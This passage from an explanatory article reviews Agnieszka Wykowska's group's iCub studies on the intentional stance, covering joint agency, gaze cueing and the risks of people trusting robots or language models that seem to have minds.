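The researchers excluded 20 of the original 72 people in the human-like group because iCub's joints failed or because face masks prevented the face recognition it needed for eye contact. They excluded nobody from the machine-like group, whose robot had its cameras switched off. Excluding failed sessions makes sense when testing the procedure as designed, but it means the result applies to people who met a working robot. The remaining groups also differed in age, averaging 35.5 years in the human-like condition and 43.5 in the machine-like one. Marchesi, De Tommaso and Wykowska had all worked on the original study, so this was not an independent test.

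Differences between people within a country may also matter. According to the InStance project's final report on CORDIS, roboticists are less likely than others to take the intentional stance toward robots, and psychotherapists are more likely to. The report attributes this to roboticists' long exposure to technology and psychotherapists' long practice in reasoning about other people's minds. Neither film experiment shows how people in these professions would respond to a laughing iCub.

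### Acting together with iCub

People who choose a different sentence about a photograph may not treat a robot differently. To look for effects on behaviour, the group ran studies in which they first made iCub seem intentional and then gave people another task.

In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects…*, a 2024 article in *Science Robotics*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues tested whether people feel joint control over what they do with iCub. In *Sense of Agency* (2026), Haggard describes the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Joint agency extends this to actions performed with a partner. For example, two people who carry a sofa upstairs may each feel that they did it together, even if one took more of the weight.

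The researchers measured this feeling indirectly. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than it was. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, explain that this effect, called intentional binding, is a sign of agency that doesn't depend on asking people how much control they felt. An early version of the 2024 study, *Neural markers of self-other integration in joint action* (2023), uses estimates of such intervals as its behavioural measure. Researchers infer joint agency when people judge the delay after a partner's action in the same way as the delay after their own.

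Participants showed joint agency with iCub when the researchers had presented it as an intentional agent, but not when they had presented it as a mechanical artefact.

The study also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. About a tenth of a second after a sound begins, EEG shows a wave called the N1, which is usually smaller when people cause the sound themselves. The standard explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its movement command to predict the sound, and responds less when the prediction is correct. A similar reduction for sounds a partner causes would suggest that people can predict those too. Navare and colleagues concluded that, when iCub seemed intentional, people predicted the results of its actions about as accurately as those of their own.

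This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than another rise on the IST would have been, because participants were judging time, not describing a mind. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* reports a similar effect with a very different robot, a simple toy. People watched it act and then judged the delay before the outcome. They underestimated the delay only if they had played a social game with the robot beforehand. Marchesi and Wykowska told Live Science that they wanted to find out whether people can bond with robots that don't look human. The toy-robot result hints that a human shape may not be essential, at least for this measure.

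But a later experiment by the same group makes the role of intentionality less certain. In Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues' *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026), a person controlled the robot throughout, so its actions had human timing. In one session participants learned this, and in another the researchers told them the robot was pre-programmed. In both sessions, participants' time estimates and brain responses were much the same for the robot's actions as for their own. The researchers concluded that moving like a human may be enough for joint agency, whatever intentions people attribute to the robot.

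The two results are compatible if a belief about the robot matters mainly when its movements are hard to predict. However, the 2026 study's evidence for joint agency is the absence of a difference, which an insensitive measure could also produce. The study's exploratory analysis of brain activity linked to movement also suggested that people disengaged from the task earlier with a robot than with a human partner.

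It is also unclear how well binding measures agency. Roselli and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a belief that one event caused another, or simply a tendency to perceive two successive events as closer together. In their experiment, binding appeared even when a button went down automatically, without a human or robot pressing it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude from work on human pairs and human-computer pairs that binding mainly reflects how predictable an action is, not intentionality or social context.

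The indirect measures also don't always agree with what people report. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense of agency*, found that an artificial partner strengthened the indirect signs of agency while people reported less control. A 2026 conference poster by Wykowska's group, listed on her IIT page, similarly reports that when a robot expressed intentionality, people's brains responded less to sensory events, as if they had predicted them, but the people reported less joint agency. So the 2024 result shows that presenting iCub as intentional changed how people processed its actions, but it is less certain whether they felt that they and the robot had acted together.

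### Following iCub's gaze

The group's other test used gaze cueing. When someone looks left, people nearby tend to shift their attention left too and respond slightly faster to whatever appears there. In the group's version, iCub sits between two screens and turns its head toward one of them. A second later, a T or a V appears on one of the screens, and the participant presses the matching key. iCub looks at the correct screen only half the time, so its gaze doesn't predict where the letter will appear. If people still respond faster when iCub has looked at the correct screen, its gaze has drawn their attention.

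Before turning, iCub either looks the participant in the eye or looks down at the desk. In Italy, Kompatsiari and colleagues found that eye contact strengthened the cueing effect. Marchesi and colleagues repeated that experiment in Singapore for the 2024 methods paper. The table shows how much faster people responded, on average, when iCub looked at the correct screen.

| Participants | After eye contact | After averted gaze |
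|---|---|---|
| Italy (32 people) | 14 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Singapore (35 people) | 17 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |

In Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues' *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention* (2025), participants shared an experience with iCub before they did the gaze task. iCub's gaze then drew their attention whether or not the robot had first made eye contact. The preprint, *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*, contrasts this with earlier studies in which only gaze that followed eye contact had an effect. The researchers suggest that people who see iCub as intentional may read meaning into its gaze in both cases, just as you may well look at the door if a friend avoids your eyes and then glances at it.

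Two papers offer some support for this reading. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) reports that people were more likely to take an ambiguous look as a message when they believed a human rather than an AI controlled the character. In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues had already found that a face's gaze directed attention more strongly when people believed the face represented a human.

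Participants who had not first shared an experience with iCub also showed cueing after averted gaze, as the table above shows, and the effect was reliable when the researchers pooled the two countries (p = .004). So finding it in the 2025 study does not show that the shared experience was responsible. It would be stronger evidence if the extra benefit of eye contact disappeared after a shared experience but remained in a comparison group drawn from the same pool of participants. The 2025 study's contrast with earlier studies is weaker evidence because those studies had different participants.

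Gaze cueing also doesn't prove that people treat a robot as a social partner. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* points out that arrows direct attention automatically too, even though people don't attribute intentions to them. The task may also weaken the impression it is meant to test, because iCub has to keep repeating the same movements. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* raises this problem for studies of the intentional stance in general.

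Even if the authors' interpretation is right, the behaviour is a head start of roughly a hundredth of a second. It provides some evidence about attention, but it is very different from deciding whether to take a robot's advice.

### Care, teaching and misplaced trust

Wykowska thinks the intentional stance could make robots more useful to people who need help. On CORDIS, she gives the example of a robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication. If the person sees the reminder as a sign that the robot wants to help, they may take it more seriously than an alarm clock, which is easy to ignore. In education, Wykowska suggests, children may stay interested for longer in a robot that they see as intentional, whereas they might abandon a "mechanical toy" after a few sessions.

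These are reasonable predictions, but the film, joint-agency and gaze studies did not test them. The group's most developed application is training for children with autism. Its 2025 publications, listed in IIT's *Publications Search*, include a randomised controlled trial of practice with a humanoid robot to improve theory of mind. That trial tests whether the training helps children understand other minds, not whether it helps them see a mind in the robot. Children may not readily see one anyway. In research covered by Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, children treated a human's gaze as a sign of intention but not a robot's.

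Wykowska doesn't claim that bonding with robots is always good, and thinks further research should find out where it benefits people. She and Marchesi told Live Science that "robots are just machines" and far less capable than the ones in films and books. They want scientists to teach the public what robots can and can't do, partly to make robots less frightening.

Recommending robots that people treat as well-meaning is compatible with reminding everyone that they are machines if people can respond to a robot as a companion without believing that it has a mind, as viewers do with a cartoon character. In the abstract of her May 2026 conference talk, *Sense of Agency in the Context of Human-Robot interaction*, Wykowska (2026) describes "partner" and "tool" as two ways of framing a robot. But the medication example depends on the "partner" framing, and the robot's apparent goodwill would lend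 just as much weight to a reminder to take the wrong dose, or to a sales pitch.

Critics of conversational AI have a similar worry. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is harmless when people apply it to a thermostat, because they soon run out of things to explain. A language model's answers are sophisticated enough to sustain the impression of a mind long after that impression has stopped being a convenient shortcut, and some users become attached to systems that feel nothing for them. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls people's readiness to see minds in language models a major problem for applying AI, but concedes that it also made the models popular.

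Both papers are mainly about software that talks, whereas iCub also has a face, a gaze and a laugh. *Responsible Humanoids* (2026) argues that a human-like body raises problems of its own for privacy, dignity and trust. In the film study, a hidden experimenter had to run the conversation, which limited the illusion. A language model could remove that limit and also help researchers study the illusion. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) have built a platform in which a language model explains the behaviour of a simulated, non-humanoid robot in terms of mental states, purpose or mechanism. The behaviour stays the same, so any change in how people see the robot must come from the words.

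Wykowska's group has begun to ask more directly what people believe about robots. In *The Awareness Attribution Scale*, Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) tested an Italian version of a questionnaire on whether people think a robot is aware, which the IST does not measure. They note that people who believe a robot can have experiences may expect different things of it. Not every judgement seems easy to shift, though. Another 2026 article by the group, listed on Wykowska's IIT page, reports that framing had little influence on the moral qualities people attributed to a humanoid robot.

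A robot that acts like a person doesn't automatically win trust, either. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. People grew more suspicious when it made mistakes, especially when it was expressive. The loss of the 20 faulty sessions in Singapore is therefore regrettable, because they might have shown whether people still warm to iCub when its joints seize up halfway through a film. People can only become wary of mistakes they notice, so this wariness offers less protection to Wykowska's elderly patient.
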